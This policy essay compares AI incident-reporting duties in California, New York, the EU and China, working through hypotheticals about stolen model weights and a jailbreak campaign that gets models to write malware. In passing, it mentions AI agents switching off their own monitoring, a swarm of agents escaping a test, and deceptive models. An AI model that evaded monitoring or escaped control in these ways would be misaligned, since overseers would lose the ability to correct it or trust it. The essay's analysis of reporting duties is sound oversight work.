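Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a leading model on 1 March, and the developer discovers the theft on 5 March. The thief has not yet used the model to hurt anyone. A developer that follows the EU's code must send its first report by 10 March. California and New York require no report, because their definition covers theft only when it results in death or injury.

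In June, somebody uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft now meets the American definition, but the developer can report it only if it finds out that the attacker used its model. It may never find out if the thief runs the model on private machines, because the developer will have no logs to check. Even if it does find out, the authorities will have lost three months in which they could have looked for the thief. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft even if it has not caused harm.

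SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a second, slightly broader definition that also covers theft leading to property damage. That definition does not apply to the duty to report.

In the second case, a criminal gang uses one jailbreak to get three developers' models to write malicious software. The gang attacks 200 companies and causes $40 million in losses, but nobody is hurt. The losses are 4 per cent of California's $1 billion threshold. Even losses of $2 billion would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk, because people directed the attacks. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight" or evades the control of its developer or user. The category for deceptive models would not apply either, because the gang deceived the models.

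In the EU, the developers would have to report the attack only if the losses amount to serious harm to property. Each would have 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved. The AI Office would then have three reports and could be the first to notice that they describe the same jailbreak. But the gang might have used each model for only part of the work, and a developer that sees a few requests for code may not connect them with an attack in the news.

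| | Stolen weights, no harm yet | Jailbreak campaign with $40 million in losses |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | No report | No report |
| **New York** | No report | No report |
| **EU: Article 55 and the code** | First report within five days | Report within 15 days if the losses count as serious harm |

If a researcher discovered the jailbreak before the gang did, none of these laws would require the developers to report it. The laws concern incidents, so they do not cover most flaws that have not yet caused harm. The researcher would have to report the jailbreak through the developers' own forms or FLARE-AI.

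### Who learns about a report

A report to California reaches few of the people who could use it. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't require the office to warn other developers or deployers, and doesn't expressly allow it to send them reports. Members of the public can't obtain the reports through a public-records request.

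The law also does not require a developer to notify the organisation its model attacked. The Australian government would therefore not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner, even under a broader definition of an incident, unless California had passed the news on through the US federal government.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. By then, an incident from January 2026 would be nearly a year old. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient and has a space for a link, so the public will probably be able to read the summary. So few companies train models of this size that readers would connect an account of a swarm of agents escaping from a test with OpenAI. If the summary gave only a total, other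 developers would not know what to search for. If no incident met the definition in 2026, the first summary may have none to describe.

California could warn some deployers without changing the law much. The centre that runs the portal also offers the state's public bodies free membership in the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The centre could use the ISAC to tell a city or county about a danger in an AI product without naming the developer that reported it.

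Large developers must also send California summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries could reveal a danger before it causes an incident, but only staff with a specific need to know may see them. SB 53 lets the office pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but that permission doesn't cover the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions in state laws, because the federal government is usually better able to act on threats to national security.

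SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would need protection from another law.

How reporting works in New York will depend largely on how the new office uses its powers, including its power to write rules. The office will issue annual reports, but the RAISE Act does not make it a body through which developers exchange information with each other.

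The AI Act requires companies and authorities to share information more widely. National authorities that receive a report under Article 73 must notify the European Commission. A company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider. A provider that decides its system breaches the Act, and corrects or withdraws it, must tell the companies that use it. A bank could therefore learn that its credit-scoring system was faulty, which neither American law would ensure. But these duties are part of the high-risk rules, which the EU has moved to postpone until December 2027 for most uses.

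Reports under Article 55 stay mainly with the AI Office, which must protect confidential business information. Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the United States could use this provision to learn about incidents that its own laws do not cover.

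### China's rule on software vulnerabilities

China requires companies to report vulnerabilities as well as incidents. Since September 2021, companies that provide "network products", which include software, have had to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Companies usually don't have a patch that quickly, so the ministry collects flaws that attackers could still exploit.

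The rules also require the company to tell the supplier if the flaw is in a component somebody else made, and to tell affected users about the risk and the repair. On paper, this gets more information to suppliers and deployers than SB 53 does. But the rules forbid sharing unpublished vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the product's provider. A Chinese developer could warn an American company about a flaw in that company's software, but could not warn the company's foreign customers until the flaw was public.

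The rules do not mention AI, but they should cover ordinary flaws in AI products, such as a coding assistant that lets an attacker run commands on a user's computer. It is much less clear that they cover a jailbreak, since the model's software may be working as its programmers intended. China's separate rules on generative AI, from August 2023, require providers to report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim. A jailbreak that produces such content could therefore lead to a report, but the report would be about what the model wrote and might not explain how the user got the model to write it.

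A government that collects unpatched flaws can warn the organisations at risk, but it can also use the flaws for its own hacking. Companies elsewhere would have reason to fear this from any government that demanded details of working attacks. SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring very little technical detail, which also makes the reports less useful to defenders.

### What other industries' experience suggests

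The clearest evidence that reporting duties can reduce harm comes from data breach laws. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. Companies may have improved their security because they knew they would have to report any breach. AI developers might respond similarly, but only if the law covered the incidents they expect to have.

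Companies also exploit gaps in definitions. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Car manufacturers took advantage of unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. One denied that certain defects existed and later recalled cars because of them. The conditions about deception and catastrophic risk in SB 53 are at least as open to dispute.

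A definition that requires serious harm also excludes most of the incidents an industry could learn from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm and 82 per cent caused none. AI incidents may not follow the same pattern, but several that developers disclosed in 2026 did little measurable damage and still exposed weaknesses that other companies could check for.

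Reports of near misses usually go to voluntary systems, which can fail. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system that inspired SAFE and had NASA run the copy too, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the aviation programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist at AI companies.

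Overlapping reporting duties can create problems. American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which duplicate each other, and the results are hard to combine. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own, so that a developer that meets the federal standard also complies with California's law. But the federal standard does not have to include reporting to California, so the state could end up with less information.

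Wei and Heim studied accidents and violations of people's rights but not attacks on AI systems, so their evidence is more relevant to an agent that deletes a company's files than to the theft of a model. They also did not calculate whether the benefits of AI incident reporting would exceed its costs.

### Whether legal duties discourage voluntary sharing

A warning from one developer to another could trigger a legal duty to report, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. Suppose Google discovers that its agents can switch off their own monitoring and warns OpenAI through the Forum's exchange. OpenAI tests its agents and finds the same flaw. If a law required developers to report every such flaw within 15 days of discovery, Google's warning would have led to OpenAI having to report. OpenAI's lawyers might prefer not to receive such warnings, and Google's lawyers might advise against sending them.

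This is a weak objection to the existing laws, though it would be a reasonable concern about a very broad one. Under SB 53, the developer has to discover an actual incident, usually one involving a death or injury, before the 15-day period starts, so a warning about a flaw would almost never start it. The EU's duties cover more incidents but still do not apply to most flaws. There is also no good evidence yet that either law has made developers share less. In aviation, airlines must report certain accidents, and pilots still send large numbers of voluntary reports to NASA.

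Fear of liability is better documented. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could demand the reports in a lawsuit. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it, nor does it protect the company from lawsuits. Companies that expect a report to end up in court may also write less down, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

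Supporters of legal duties argue that voluntary schemes have been tried and are not enough. The California Legislature found that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The record since then gives this view some support. For example, OpenAI stayed silent about the German wiki hijacking, and the Forum and MITRE have not published figures.

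But in 2026 the public learned far more from voluntary disclosure than from the new duties. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's four intrusions and many smaller cases, although SB 53 did not require them to. The law did not cover these events because its threshold is very high, so California has not yet tested whether a duty would produce more or better information than companies volunteer. *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends SB 53 as a first step but concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

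Arnold and Llerena would make the duty broader but easier to meet. Developers would report events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. For most of these, developers could send a brief notice at first and provide the details once they had dealt with the incident. This would also address the Forum's complaint that short deadlines leave no time for proper analysis. The authorities would need the power to ask follow-up questions and enough experts to understand the answers.

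A broader duty would make the Forum's concern more serious, because more warnings between developers would be about reportable events. Legislators could reduce the conflict by specifying that a warning from another company does not by itself start the reporting period. In the example, OpenAI would not have to report the flaw Google told it about, but it would have to report if its own agents had already used that flaw to escape monitoring. Legislators could also bar the attorney general from basing a penalty on a prompt, honest report, while still letting the state punish companies that hide incidents.
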